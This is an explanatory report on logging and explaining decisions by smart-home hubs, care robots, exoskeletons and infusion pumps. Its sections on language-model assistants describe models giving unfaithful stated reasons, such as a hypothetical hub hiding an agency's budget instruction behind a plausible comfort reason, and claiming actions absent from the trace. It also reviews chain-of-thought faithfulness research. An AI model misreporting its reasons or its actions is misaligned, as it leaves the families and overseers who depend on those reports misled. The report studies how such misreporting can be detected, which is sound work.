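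SHAP also took more than 11 minutes to explain one activity on the researchers' desktop processor, compared with about six seconds for LIME. A faster computer would reduce the wait, but a caregiver who has just received an alert needs an answer within seconds. A smart home could send the label and raw readings first and the explanation later.

### Testing an explanation

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people what they think of them. The questionnaire in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers whether an explanation is satisfying, seems complete, has enough detail and is useful to the reader's goals. It also covers whether the system did what it should have done, which is closer to the judgement an administrator has to make. Ratings are useful because people won't keep reading reports they find confusing, but they don't show whether an explanation is true.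 The explanation of Alice's lamp is false, but people who don't know that could rate it highly because it is short, clear and easy to act on.

Before testing an explanation on people, developers should check that it correctly describes why the device acted. In a rule-based home, they can change the condition given in the explanation, rerun the rules and see whether the outcome changes. For a learned model, they can remove the readings cited in the explanation and see whether the label changes. If "sleeping" remains the most likely label without the three readings that supposedly led to it, those readings were probably not the main reason.

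The next step is to test what readers can do with the explanation. In a prediction test, researchers would show the daughter why the door unlocked at 11:06, then ask whether it would unlock if the vacuum ran at nine in the evening. In a repair test, she would change one setting, and the researchers would replay a month of recorded events under the new policy. They would count how often the door still unlocked in an empty flat and how often it now kept a carer waiting outside. Other participants would do the same tasks with only the raw log, so the researchers could see whether the explanation helped.

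According to Koeman and colleagues, programmers found faults substantially faster with the Whyline, a tool that answers "why did" and "why didn't" questions about a program's output. But the Whyline does not suit programs that run for more than a few minutes, and its users were experts. Das and colleagues cite their own earlier work with non-experts, who had to identify why a robot had failed and choose a way to recover. Participants did best with explanations that included the robot's surroundings and what had happened earlier.

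In an override test, people would decide when to accept a device's decision and when to step in. The test has to include both right and wrong decisions, and count both the errors people let through and the good decisions they cancel. In the study about Pat, a caregiver who believed every label would never have been wrong, but with the model's real output, the same caregiver would have missed most of the meals the model failed to recognise.

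## Can the reasons given by a device run by a language model be believed?

A program can explain why the front door unlocked by reading the unlock rule. Many newer home assistants have no such rule, because a language model chooses their actions. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text, including commands. If someone asks one of these assistants why it turned the heating down, it answers immediately in fluent English. But the same model produces that answer, and nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the command.

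### From a request to a tool call

The model has no direct connection to the lamps and locks. It asks a platform to act by calling tools, which are functions that the platform offers it. Home Assistant documents the exchange for developers, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The hub sends the model the person's request, instructions on how to behave, and a list of tools with their descriptions. The model also receives information about the home's devices, or fetches it with a tool.
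2. The model replies with text, a tool call or both. A tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments (such as "kitchen light" and "on") and an identifier.
3. Home Assistant checks that the arguments have the right form, runs the tool and returns the result, with a marker if the call failed.
4. The model reads the result and either calls another tool or writes a final reply, which the hub displays or speaks. The sample code allows ten rounds.

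According to Home Assistant's *Anthropic*, a guide to using Anthropic's Claude models with the hub, the owner chooses which devices the model can reach. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains that, by default, the older, rule-based assistant handles requests first and passes on to the model only those it cannot understand. It handles "Turn on the kitchen light" itself but passes on "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" The light comes on either way, so its history cannot show which program turned it on.

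### What owners can see in late 2026

Google is replacing its old Assistant on speakers and displays with a language model (*Gemini for Home*), and Amazon's Alexa+ also uses language models. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* describes Home History, which stores spoken requests for 18 months unless the owner changes the period or turns it off. The Google Home app also has an Activity list of events in the home, but including events from other companies' lights and appliances requires a paid subscription. Google's description of Home History does not mention the commands that the model sent or its reasons for them. Someone using Gemini might therefore find their request in one list and the resulting change to the heating in the other, and have to match them by time.

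Home Assistant shows more. Its April release added a "Show details" section under each of the model's replies, which lists the model's reasoning and its tool calls, with their arguments and results. Frenck's release notes, *2026.4* (2026), recommend it for finding faults, but at first it worked only in a desktop web browser. The dialog that traces a change to its cause was added in September, according to Frenck's *2026.9* (2026). In November, Home Assistant added an action history, according to the developers' description reproduced in Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026). The history lists each action with its targets, time and cause, and the details include the user, the context identifier and the data sent with the command.

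The cause recorded in a log can still be misleading. Home Assistant lets administrators filter activity by what triggered it, with categories for people, automations, scripts and integrations. But each tool the model calls receives the context of the original request, so an action the model chose can appear under the name of the person who made the request. If a daughter types "make Mum comfortable" and the model opens a window, the history may show that she opened it. The entry needs a separate field showing that a model chose the action.

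A model can also control the home from outside the hub. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes a connection that lets other companies' AI apps use the same tools. The hub can then record the commands it receives, but the conversation and any reasoning stay in the other app.

### Three records of one decision

Suppose the care agency has connected a language model to the hub in the mother's flat. Last winter someone at the agency added a line to the model's instructions: "Heating is over budget, so keep costs down at night." At 21:40 one evening the daughter types, "Get the flat ready for the night." The bedroom is at 20 degrees, and the model lowers the heating target to 17. The hub stores three kinds of record:

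| Record | Content | Source | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call and result | At 21:40:06, set the heating target to 17; the thermostat reports 17 | The hub | Yes |
| Input and version | The daughter's request, the agency's instructions, the device readings, the list of tools, and the model's name and version | The hub | Yes |
| Stated reason | "I lowered the heating because the bedroom was too warm for sleeping." | The model | No |

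The reason is plausible, and the bedroom reading in the input seems to support it. To test it, a technician connects the same version of the model to a simulated thermostat and gives the model the same input 20 times, because a language model can respond differently each time. The model lowers the target in 19 runs. With a bedroom reading of 17 instead of 20, it still lowers the target in 18. When the technician restores the original reading and deletes the agency's line about costs, it lowers the target in only one. That line led to the command, but the stated reason did not mention it.

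If the daughter believes the stated reason, she may tell the hub that her mother likes a warm bedroom, but the budget line will still be there the next night. The correct remedy is to ring the agency.

The technician could run this test only because the hub had saved the input and version, which are hard to reconstruct later. Home Assistant builds a new list of tools for each request, and add-on software can contribute tools and instructions. The rule-based assistant can also share recent commands with the model. Android Authority's *Google Home's latest update tackles one of voice control's biggest annoyances* (2026) reports that Gemini now keeps track of a conversation for up to 15 minutes, so something a visitor said ten minutes earlier may have affected the action. The model version can also change easily. Home Assistant allows a different model for each voice device, and one click can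 move every automation that uses its shared AI setting to a newer model.

If the daughter waits until morning to ask why the flat was cold, her question starts a new run of the model. Unless the hub supplies the previous evening's records, the model has to make up a plausible reason from whatever its input contains.

### Errors that the record can expose

A hallucination, as *LAAF* (2026) defines it, is fluent, well-formed output that lacks support in the model's input, in the material it retrieved or in the world. A confident tone is no guide, because models can hedge when they are right and assert things when they are wrong. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of language-model agents on office software, divides such errors into types that a hub could also look for:

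- The model claims an action that does not appear in the trace.
- It claims to have finished a task when the evidence shows otherwise.
- It invents a detail, such as a name, an identifier or a time.
- It refers to information that was in neither its input nor any result.

A program can catch many of these errors by comparing the reply with the tool calls and their results. In *Local LLM*, a thread on Home Assistant's forum, a user posted the raw record of a small model trying to play music. The model finished a sentence ending in "now" and sent the command to play about a quarter of a second later. According to the thread's title, the hub could not find the tool the model had called. Anyone who read only the model's reply could have thought the music was starting.

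Some tools run on the model provider's computers, and Home Assistant marks calls to them as external because it does not carry them out. It can store what the provider reports about such a call, but it cannot confirm the result.

A false reason can pass all of these checks. In the heating example, the model did lower the target, the thermostat confirmed it and the bedroom was at 20 degrees. Each fact in the model's sentence matches an entry, but the bedroom's temperature was not the reason the model lowered the target.

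### The sleep-support agent

In *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support*, Rezaee and Boccagno (2026) describe an agent they built that records its reasons every time it runs. Once a day, Home Assistant starts Claude Code, a language-model agent made by Anthropic. The agent reads 30 days of data on sleep, steps, phone and television use and bedtime routines, and decides whether to add, change, keep or remove reminders that Home Assistant sends to the user's phone. Its instructions, kept in a plain text file that a user can edit, allow at most three reminders a day.

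After each run, the agent saves a log of the dates and amount of data it examined, any missing data, and the patterns it found. The log also includes the existing reminders, the agent's decision on each one, its reasoning, and any changes or errors. A supervisor can therefore tell a day when the agent saw no need for a change from a day when it failed to run. The reminders alone would look the same in both cases.

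The researchers tested the agent with only the first author's data, running it eight times between 14 and 20 August 2026. In the first three runs it recorded that the patterns were unclear or rested on too little data. On 16 August it recorded that shorter sleep had repeatedly coincided with fewer steps, and it added a reminder to take an afternoon walk. In the last four runs it kept the reminder because too little time had passed to judge it.

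The contents of the log are a good model for other devices, but the test shows only that the software works. Rezaee and Boccagno say that they did not test whether the reminder improved sleep, and that a successful run does not mean the decision was appropriate. They also did not test whether the reasons in the log were the ones that determined the decision.

The 30-day periods that the agent examined on 15 and 16 August share 29 days, yet it reported "no clear pattern" on the first date and created a new reminder on the second. The extra day of data may have changed the result, or the model might have given either answer on either day. The log does not show which, but someone could test this by running the agent ten times on each day's data. An agent that compares sleep with several habits every day will also find some patterns by chance.

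The agent writes this log itself, including the record of what it changed. Home Assistant stores the reminders in a separate file of automations, so a supervisor can compare the file before and after a run without relying on the agent's account. Rezaee and Boccagno's list of items for the log omits the model's version, which anyone repeating the decision would need.

### Experiments with hidden hints

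The line about heating costs resembles the hints that researchers use to test a model's stated reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it.

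In most cases, the model's reasoning did not acknowledge the hint, so someone who relied on that reasoning would not have found out about it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate of acknowledgement below 20%. Anthropic's own averages across six kinds of hint were somewhat higher, at 25% for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

The percentages come from early 2025 models answering exam questions, so they do not apply to a home hub in late 2026. The experiment also measures omission, and a model that leaves out a hint may still give other reasons that played some part. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that do not reason at length. That comparison used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

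*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how far a supervisor can rely on the reasoning to reveal the important factors. Suppose the model in the flat had written that it was late, that the windows were closed and that people usually sleep better in a cool room. All of this might have had some influence, so the reasoning could appear faithful, but the daughter would still not learn about the budget line.

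### Changing the reasoning or the facts

Other experiments interfere with the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* summarises early work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning probably had little effect on it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, researchers similarly inserted an error and measured whether the model's continuation followed it. They found that models sometimes bypass what they have written. According to the paper's subtitle, task difficulty shapes the causal role of the reasoning.

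*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which a model's reasoning tended to be faithful when the task required it. It also cites work showing that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This is discouraging for household devices, because most of their decisions are easy. A model can decide to turn down a thermostat without reasoning at length, so any reasoning it writes may have little to do with the choice. Written reasoning is more likely to be necessary for harder tasks, such as fitting a week's medicine reminders around three carers' visits.

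An easier test for a supervisor is to change the facts, as with explanations from rules. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a version of this test for language models in which the researcher changes the factor presented as decisive in the model's reasoning. In the heating example, the technician did this by lowering the bedroom reading to 17. Based on its stated reason, the model should then have left the heating alone, but it did not.

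This test can refute a reason more firmly than it can confirm one. If the heating had stayed on in the cooler bedroom, temperature would have mattered, but the budget line might have mattered too. The technician found the real cause only by removing suspicious lines from the saved input. Few families could do this, but a manufacturer could run such tests on common requests before releasing each new version of the model.

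### Why the reasoning is still worth recording

Suppose the model turns off the heating at three in the afternoon while the mother is sitting in her chair. The input shows that her phone is away from home, that the hall sensor has been quiet for two hours and that it is 12 degrees outside. The tool call shows the command. The reasoning contains the sentence "The phone is away, so nobody is home," but a carer had taken the phone to be repaired. The daughter might not have guessed from the readings alone which one mattered, and the reasoning gives her a specific explanation to test.

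Reasoning that reveals a problem is therefore more useful than reasoning that seems fine. A model is unlikely to write "nobody is home" unless that assumption played some part in the command, and even if it played none, the daughter has found a false belief that could affect the next decision. A sensible account of a cool bedroom is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model can produce one whatever led to the command. A supervisor should use stated reasons to find problems to investigate, and should not close an investigation because a reason sounds good.

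The hub should keep both the reasoning the model writes before it acts and the reply it shows afterwards. *Lie to Me* cites a study which found that the internal reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two diverge in models that anyone can download. In the heating example, the budget line might have appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply to the daughter, and nobody could check this if the hub stored only the reply.

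The hub should also label the reasoning as the model's own account and keep it out of the decision record's field for the rule or calculation. The reason text in OpenAPS comes from the same checks that set the dose, but a language model's sentence has no such fixed connection to its choice, even if it looks the same on the screen.

### When a model narrates a robot's log

A language model can also explain decisions that it did not make. For example, a robot's ordinary control software can choose the actions and write the log, while the model uses the log to answer questions from people who cannot read it. This avoids part of the problem because the log exists independently of the model, although the model can still misread it.

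*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built for a mobile robot. A recorder saves the robot's messages, and a second program removes clutter and links related entries. When someone asks a question, the system searches the log for the most relevant pieces and passes them to the language model with the question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model draw on facts from the log without having to process all of it.

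The researchers sent the robot to three destinations in each of three scenarios. The first had no obstacles. In the second, an obstacle forced the robot to find another route. In the third, an additional obstacle blocked the only door to the first destination, so the robot abandoned that goal and went on to the other two. The researchers asked each of 16 questions six times per scenario, for a total of 288 answers, and used a second language model, GPT-4, to grade them against reference answers.

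The system did well on questions about changes of route. Its mistakes were in places that would matter to a care manager:

- It sometimes failed to recognise that a journey which had started normally ended in cancellation.
- It mixed up the order of the destinations, most often in the simplest scenario, where it answered only a little over half of the questions about goals and locations correctly.
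- It confused the robot's position before the task with its position when it started moving.
- After the blocked door, it could not always tell whether a part of the software that had failed had since recovered.

The system also had trouble with the broad question "What has happened in this ROS 2 log regarding navigation?" (ROS 2 is the robot's software framework). In the third scenario, it initially answered correctly less than 65% of the time, because it sometimes focused on software components and sometimes on locations or times. After the researchers instructed it to describe the sequence of goals, its accuracy on overview questions rose to around 75% or more in all three scenarios. A family should therefore get a better daily summary by asking a fixed list of questions, such as "Which tasks did the robot start, finish and abandon?", than by asking "How did it go today?"

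Seventeen people also rated a set of the answers for clarity, completeness, usefulness and similar qualities, and mostly gave the highest marks. They disagreed widely about how useful the factually wrong answers were, so some of them evidently did not mark those answers down for the errors.

Today's models would make fewer of these mistakes, but Fernández-Becerra and colleagues attribute several of them to the search step, which may pick the wrong pieces of the log. Even a better model can't report the cancelled journey if the search doesn't retrieve that entry.

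### From research robots to household summaries

Later systems mostly change the information given to the model. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes some that put the robot's decision structure into the model's instructions, and others that detect key events and build a memory of them that includes the robot's internal state and surroundings. The paper's own system adjusts the amount of detail to the person asking. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) combines the model with an ontology, a formal description of the things in the robot's world and how they relate.

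Households can now buy something similar. Droid Life (2026) reports that a Google feature for asking Gemini about past events, previously limited to the United States, is now available in all supported countries and languages. An owner with the more expensive subscription can ask "What happened while I was at work today?" and get a summary of key events, or ask whether the dog went on the couch and get an answer based on the camera history. Home Assistant's December release lets an AI assistant read automations and their traces, so the daughter could ask why the door unlocked at 11:06 and the assistant could look up the run.

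A summary of key events depends on what the model counts as key. If the door unlocked at 11:06 and locked again at 11:10, a model could reasonably leave this out of a summary of the day, and the daughter would not know to ask about it. If the device's memory is built from key events, the unlocking can be left out of that too, before anyone asks a question.

### Linking each sentence to an entry

One safeguard is to make the model attach a log entry to every sentence, and to have an ordinary program check each link before the reader sees the summary. Suppose a care robot in the flat was supposed to collect the mother's tablets from the kitchen and take them to her bedroom. The model writes three sentences:

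| Sentence | Linked entry | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot reached the kitchen at 14:02." | 41: kitchen goal reached, 14:02 | Correct |
| "It then took the tablets to the bedroom." | 47: bedroom goal started, 14:05 | Wrong: the entry shows only a start, and entry 52 shows that the robot abandoned the goal at 14:07 |
| "It returned to its dock because it had finished." | 58: docked, 14:10 | The docking is correct, but no entry supports the reason |

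The second sentence links to a real entry about the right room, so a program that checked only whether the entry existed would accept it. The program also has to compare the device, the time and the outcome, and look for later entries about the same task. Separate log fields for "started", "reached" and "abandoned" make this much easier.

For the third sentence, the program needs a recorded causal link, such as Home Assistant's context identifiers or a provenance graph. If it finds none, it should delete the reason or mark it as a guess. Here, the guess would have hidden that the mother did not get her tablets.

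Links do not show what a summary leaves out, so the program should also search the log for any failures, abandoned tasks and human interventions missing from the summary, and add them in fixed wording. It should calculate totals and durations itself, because arithmetic does not require a language model. The finished report might read: "The robot reached the kitchen at 14:02. It started towards the bedroom at 14:05 but gave up at 14:07. The log contains no reason. It returned to its dock at 14:10."

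These checks take little computing power for a few sentences a day, but they require a program that can interpret each type of entry. For the most serious events, such as an insulin dose or an unlocked front door, a manufacturer could skip the model and fill in a fixed sentence from the decision record. The daughter could still use the model to ask follow-up questions, with the entries displayed beside its answers.

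## Can a log be relied on after an accident?

An administrator can check a summary against the log only if the log is complete and nobody has changed it. After an accident, both conditions are in doubt. The device may have recorded over the relevant hour, or the fault that caused the accident may also have stopped the recording. The company that holds the data may be the one the family blames. Aircraft carry flight data recorders to deal with such problems, and roboticists have tried to adapt the idea.

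### A flight recorder for robots

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry a recorder that continuously stores sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one. They called the recorder "ethical" because they thought it would be unethical to leave it out. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lists questions that still needed research: what the recorder should store, how often and over what period, and how to keep the data private.

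*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented case to show how investigators might read such a recorder. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, slips off a chair while reaching for a high cupboard. The robot should call for help if she falls, but it doesn't, and a neighbour finds her on the floor. The recorder covers the previous 24 hours and has no entry for a fall.

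That gap could mean several things, so the investigators need the surrounding entries to interpret it. Those entries show that the robot kept losing its connection to the home hub, including at the time of the fall, and that its camera and navigation sensors were producing bad data. The investigators learned from interviews that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which probably caused the bad data. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it would not have helped because its signal went through the same hub.

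The robot had noticed the lost connection and asked Rose aloud for help several times, but she probably did not understand the problem. The investigators recommend that the robot alert a maintenance engineer over a mobile phone link instead.

### What the draft standard stores

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a first draft of an open standard. It describes a software module that runs beside the robot's control program or on a separate computer, and it defines three types of record:

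| Record type | Number stored | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name and maker, the contact details of a responsible person, and the recorder's version |
| Data data | One | How many robot data records there are, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and where the next one will go |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Sensor readings, motor commands and positions, battery level, users' commands, the robot's replies and its decisions |

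Every record also contains the date, the time and a short code for detecting damage.

One field in the robot data holds a decision and its reason, as a four-digit code followed by text. The IEEE standard expects this information at level 4 for investigators. In the draft's example, the entry is "0020:obstacle detected", and a comment explains that code 0020 means turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right. An investigator can compare this with the rest of the record, in which two of the eight infrared sensors read higher than the others and the two wheels have values of opposite sign, as expected of a robot turning on the spot.

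The draft lets the manufacturer or operator define each code, so the investigator also needs their list of definitions. The reason may be blank, and the whole decision field is optional, as is every other field that describes what the robot sensed or did. A robot data record could therefore comply while containing only its size, the time and the damage code.

Data must flow only from the robot to the recorder. The recorder must not affect the robot, so investigators should be able to rule it out as a cause of the accident. But the draft also suggests that a robot could use the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" Winfield and colleagues admit in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot's control system would have to read its own recorder. A manufacturer could avoid most of the problem by sending a copy of the records to a separate program that answers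 instead, such as an app on a relative's phone.

### How pictures crowd out decisions

By default, the draft's recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds. It takes a camera picture every ten seconds or less often, and stores users' commands as they arrive. When the memory is full, each new record replaces the oldest one.

In the draft's sample log, each picture is 307,200 bytes long. One picture every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, or about 2.65 gigabytes. The draft also requires the recorder to write each picture as hexadecimal text, which takes two characters per byte and doubles the total to about 5.3 gigabytes a day. A 32-gigabyte memory card would be full in six days. The real figure may be lower, because 307,200 is exactly the number of pixels in a 640-by-480 picture, and compression normally reduces such a picture to far fewer bytes.

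Sensor records need much less space than pictures. At 300 characters every two seconds, they would take about 13 megabytes a day, or less than 5 gigabytes a year. But the draft puts pictures and sensor records in the same queue, so at these settings a single day of pictures can push out a year of decisions. A manufacturer could prevent this by storing the pictures in a separate part of memory.

According to Winfield and colleagues, a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. Those periods suit crashes, which people notice at once and which usually stop the machine, but a care robot can keep working after an accident. If a woman who lives alone falls on Friday evening and a neighbour finds her on Sunday, a recorder with 24 hours of memory will have overwritten its record of the fall with later records of the robot moving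 around her flat.

The recorder should therefore make a protected copy whenever the robot detects a fall, an emergency stop or a loss of power. Rose's robot never detected her fall, so carers also need a simple instruction to switch the robot off and keep it off until someone has copied the data.

Even a complete log has gaps between its entries. If a robot's log has one record every two seconds, its arm can hit someone and draw back between two records, leaving no trace in either. Larger gaps are easier to find. The draft's sample "data data" record lists 400 robot records, the oldest from 1 March 2022 and the newest from 1 May. At one record every two seconds, 400 records cover about 13 minutes. If a real recorder contained these figures, the robot might have been switched off for nearly the whole two months, or thousands of records might be missing. A serial number on each robot record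 would help investigators tell the difference, but the draft does not include one.

### The staged exoskeleton accident

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a recorder in a mock accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. People acted it out, and two investigators who did not know the story had to work out what had happened.

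The exoskeleton, made by a company called Tribonix, fits on the upper arms and forearms and powers the elbows as they bend and straighten. Its designers intended it for rehabilitation, but in the story it helps a warehouse worker lift boxes. It responds to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, which it measures by electromyography (EMG).

The cast was Paul, who wore the exoskeleton; his co-worker and supervisor Mike; a second supervisor; a senior manager; a paramedic; and an expert from the manufacturer. Only the person playing Paul knew the whole story in advance. The others knew their own roles and made up their lines.

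Paul and Mike argue while shelving boxes, and in the scuffle Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him with his exoskeleton's extra strength, which Paul denies. The manager advises Paul to take a break, but he carries on alone without waiting for a new supervisor, and a box falls on his face. The new supervisor finds him unconscious, and the paramedic cannot move his injured arm because the exoskeleton is stiff. Paul later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face. The manager suspects that Paul was upset and made a wrong movement. In fact, the organisers had disconnected the power while Paul was not moving a box.

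A small computer in the exoskeleton sent 12 values per second over Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored them in a file:

- four muscle signals, from the biceps and triceps of each arm
- two decision signals, which activated the left and right elbow motors
- the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

On the day, a minor fault that nobody had planned stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle signals.

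The investigators inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed everyone and then read the data. They realised that they had two accidents to explain. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike during the scuffle or Mike had tripped. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed him, but they had low confidence in this without the muscle signals.

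The recorder could also have missed a shove during the scuffle, because it took one reading per second and a shove can be over in less. It measured only the elbows, so it could have missed a push from the shoulder or with the weight of the body.

The investigators had high confidence about Paul's fall. He had ignored the advice to rest and broken the rule about working with a supervisor, and the exoskeleton had lost all power while he was lifting a box. Their evidence for the loss of power was that every value in the log had dropped to zero. They made four recommendations:

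- Co-workers must keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton.
- Workers must obey a senior manager's instruction to stop or to wait for a supervisor.
- The manufacturer should add a fail-safe so that a power failure cannot freeze the exoskeleton under load.
- The exoskeleton should sound an alarm if its muscle sensors fail.

The last recommendation came from the unplanned fault. An alarm would also have helped the organisers, since they could have repaired the recorder before they began.

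### Did the zeros prove a power failure?

Records full of zeros could mean either that the robot failed or that the recorder was faulty. Winfield and colleagues give this as the reason for a suggestion, made in the debriefing, that the recorder needs a "heartbeat", a regular record showing that the robot is switched on and working. This contradicts their description, earlier in the same paper, of the zeros as clear and unambiguous evidence that the power failed.

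The temperatures support this. An elbow joint in a laboratory cannot cool to zero degrees within a second, so the zero must have stood for a missing reading. A break in the Bluetooth link or a loose cable might have produced the same row of zeros if the software filled in missing values that way. If the small computer in the exoskeleton had lost power as well, it could not have sent any zeros, so the laptop must have added them. Four of the 12 values were already missing that day because of a fault, so the investigators had good reason to suspect the recorder.

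They were right about the power, but the zeros alone could not have justified their confidence. A power failure is the best explanation only when the data and the testimony are taken together. It fits both Paul's account of an exoskeleton that stopped responding and the paramedic's account of a stiff arm, while a broken Bluetooth link would explain neither. A jammed joint would explain the stiffness but not the zeros.

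A heartbeat signal would remove some of the doubt. If it continued while the other values were zero, the fault would probably be in the sensors or their cables. If it stopped, either the power or the radio link could have failed. To tell which, the recorder would have to be inside the exoskeleton, have its own battery, and measure the supply voltage directly. It should also record "no reading" when a value is missing, and zero only when it measures zero.

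The paper concludes that the recorder played a critical role, but the researchers did not run an investigation without it for comparison. A team with only the witnesses and the exoskeleton might also have suspected a power failure. To measure what the recorder adds, researchers could give several teams the same witnesses and equipment and withhold the recorder's data from half of them. They would also need to vary the cause of the accident, because a team that assumed a power failure every time would have been right in this case.

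The participants were also not entirely independent. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had helped write the 2020 framework for investigating robot accidents, and a co-author of the paper played the manufacturer's expert. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) had set out an earlier plan for a team that included expertise in the type of robot involved and excluded the project's researchers. The two investigators in Bristol said they missed having an exoskeleton specialist.

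They also had trouble interpreting the data and wanted a tool to plot it over time or play it back. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask more precise questions. But they also saw a danger in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive but records only part of what happened. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, likewise warn against accepting a robot's account of itself as neutral. In their view, the recorder improves safety only as part of an investigation by people, who also question witnesses and experts.

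### A log that settled the facts

Hospital infusion pumps have kept logs for years, and investigators have had to rely on those logs after patients were harmed. The pumps are less autonomous than the devices in this report, since most deliver a drug at the rate a nurse sets.

ISMP Canada, a non-profit organisation that analyses medication errors, examined the death of a 43-year-old woman being treated for cancer in its *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007). On 31 July 2006, a clinic sent her away with a portable pump meant to deliver fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, over four days. The bag was empty after about four hours. No antidote existed, and she died on 22 August.

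The empty bag could have meant that the pump had run faster than its setting or that someone had entered the wrong setting. The next morning, the unit manager and the nurse who had programmed the pump checked its data history and confirmed that it had been set to 28.8 millilitres per hour instead of 1.2.

The log therefore showed within a day what had happened, but finding out why took a much longer investigation. The nurse had not divided the daily rate by 24 to get the hourly rate. The pharmacy's label displayed the 24-hour figure prominently and put the hourly rate in brackets, so the wrong answer matched a number on the label. A second nurse checked the calculation mentally and on paper, without a calculator, and confirmed the wrong answer. The pump did not display how long the infusion would last at that rate, information that might have alerted both nurses to the error.

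ISMP Canada's team identified 16 causal factors, using interviews, documents and a test of how easily people could program the pump. An investigator with only the log might have blamed one nurse and left the label unchanged.

### A log that did not

*Difficulty Using Smart Pump Logs to Recreate a Patient Safety Event* (Ibey, Andrews and Ferreira, 2016) describes a 2013 incident at a Canadian hospital that was hard to reconstruct from the pump's logs. A 75-year-old man in intensive care was receiving dopamine to support his blood pressure when the pump sounded an alarm and displayed "communication error". The nurse, who had never seen this message, tried to clear it, switched the pump off and on, and finally disconnected the dopamine module and reprogrammed it. In about two minutes, his blood pressure fell from 109/50 to 60/30 and his heart stopped. The staff revived him.

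The hospital set aside the pump that had raised the alarm, but its engineers later learned that the patient had been connected to other equipment, which was already back in use. They could find that equipment only because someone had entered the patient's record number into the system, a step the pumps did not require. They traced three control units and nine drug modules. The event log of one control unit was unavailable, and another had recorded nothing for the relevant period.

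The remaining logs were hard to use. Much of the text was in code, and the manufacturer had to explain it in plain language. The hospital's server recorded only the occasions when someone went outside the preset drug limits, so the engineers had to download everything else from the pumps by cable. They combined the logs with the patient's chart, the drug orders and interviews, and drew the timeline by hand.

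They found the cause by inspecting the equipment. The metal contacts between the control unit and the modules were corroded and had fluff on them, probably because staff had cleaned the pumps with wipes unsuitable for the contacts. All the equipment had passed the manufacturer's functional tests. The company then explained that the message meant the module had lost contact with its control unit, and that the pump was designed to keep delivering the drug at the set rate in this state. Disconnecting the module had interrupted the treatment.

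Ibey and colleagues conclude that the logs were not designed for reconstructing an incident. They recommend that pumps send their full event logs to a central server, and that all pumps attached to one patient record their data as a single system. A home with a hub, a care robot and an insulin pump has the same problem, and usually there is no engineer to put together a timeline. After a serious accident, the family or care agency should set aside every device that was in use and note its serial number, even if only one seems to have failed.

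Logs can also help when the device stopped working. *Sudden death due to diabetic ketoacidosis following power failure* (Kjærulff and Astrup, 2019) describes a 31-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who was found dead in his apartment, with his insulin pump in pieces in another room. Kjærulff and Astrup used the pump's data and the autopsy to trace the events before his death.

### Detecting a changed record

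In these cases, the difficulty was missing or unreadable data, not forgery. But when a log could determine who pays compensation, people need a way to tell whether somebody has edited it.

The damage code in the draft standard is a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a record. If a failing memory chip changes a digit, the contents no longer match the code. A checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who edits the record can calculate a new code and replace the old one.

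A tamper-evident log uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different text that produces the same code. Someone could still replace both a record and its code, so the program links the records into a chain by including each record's code in the next one.

Suppose the hub in the mother's flat keeps such a chain. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer:

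| Entry | Event | Previous code | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:06:12, motion detected in the hall | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:06:13, Unlock on Presence unlocks the front door | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 11:10:02, front door locked | b940 | 25fa |

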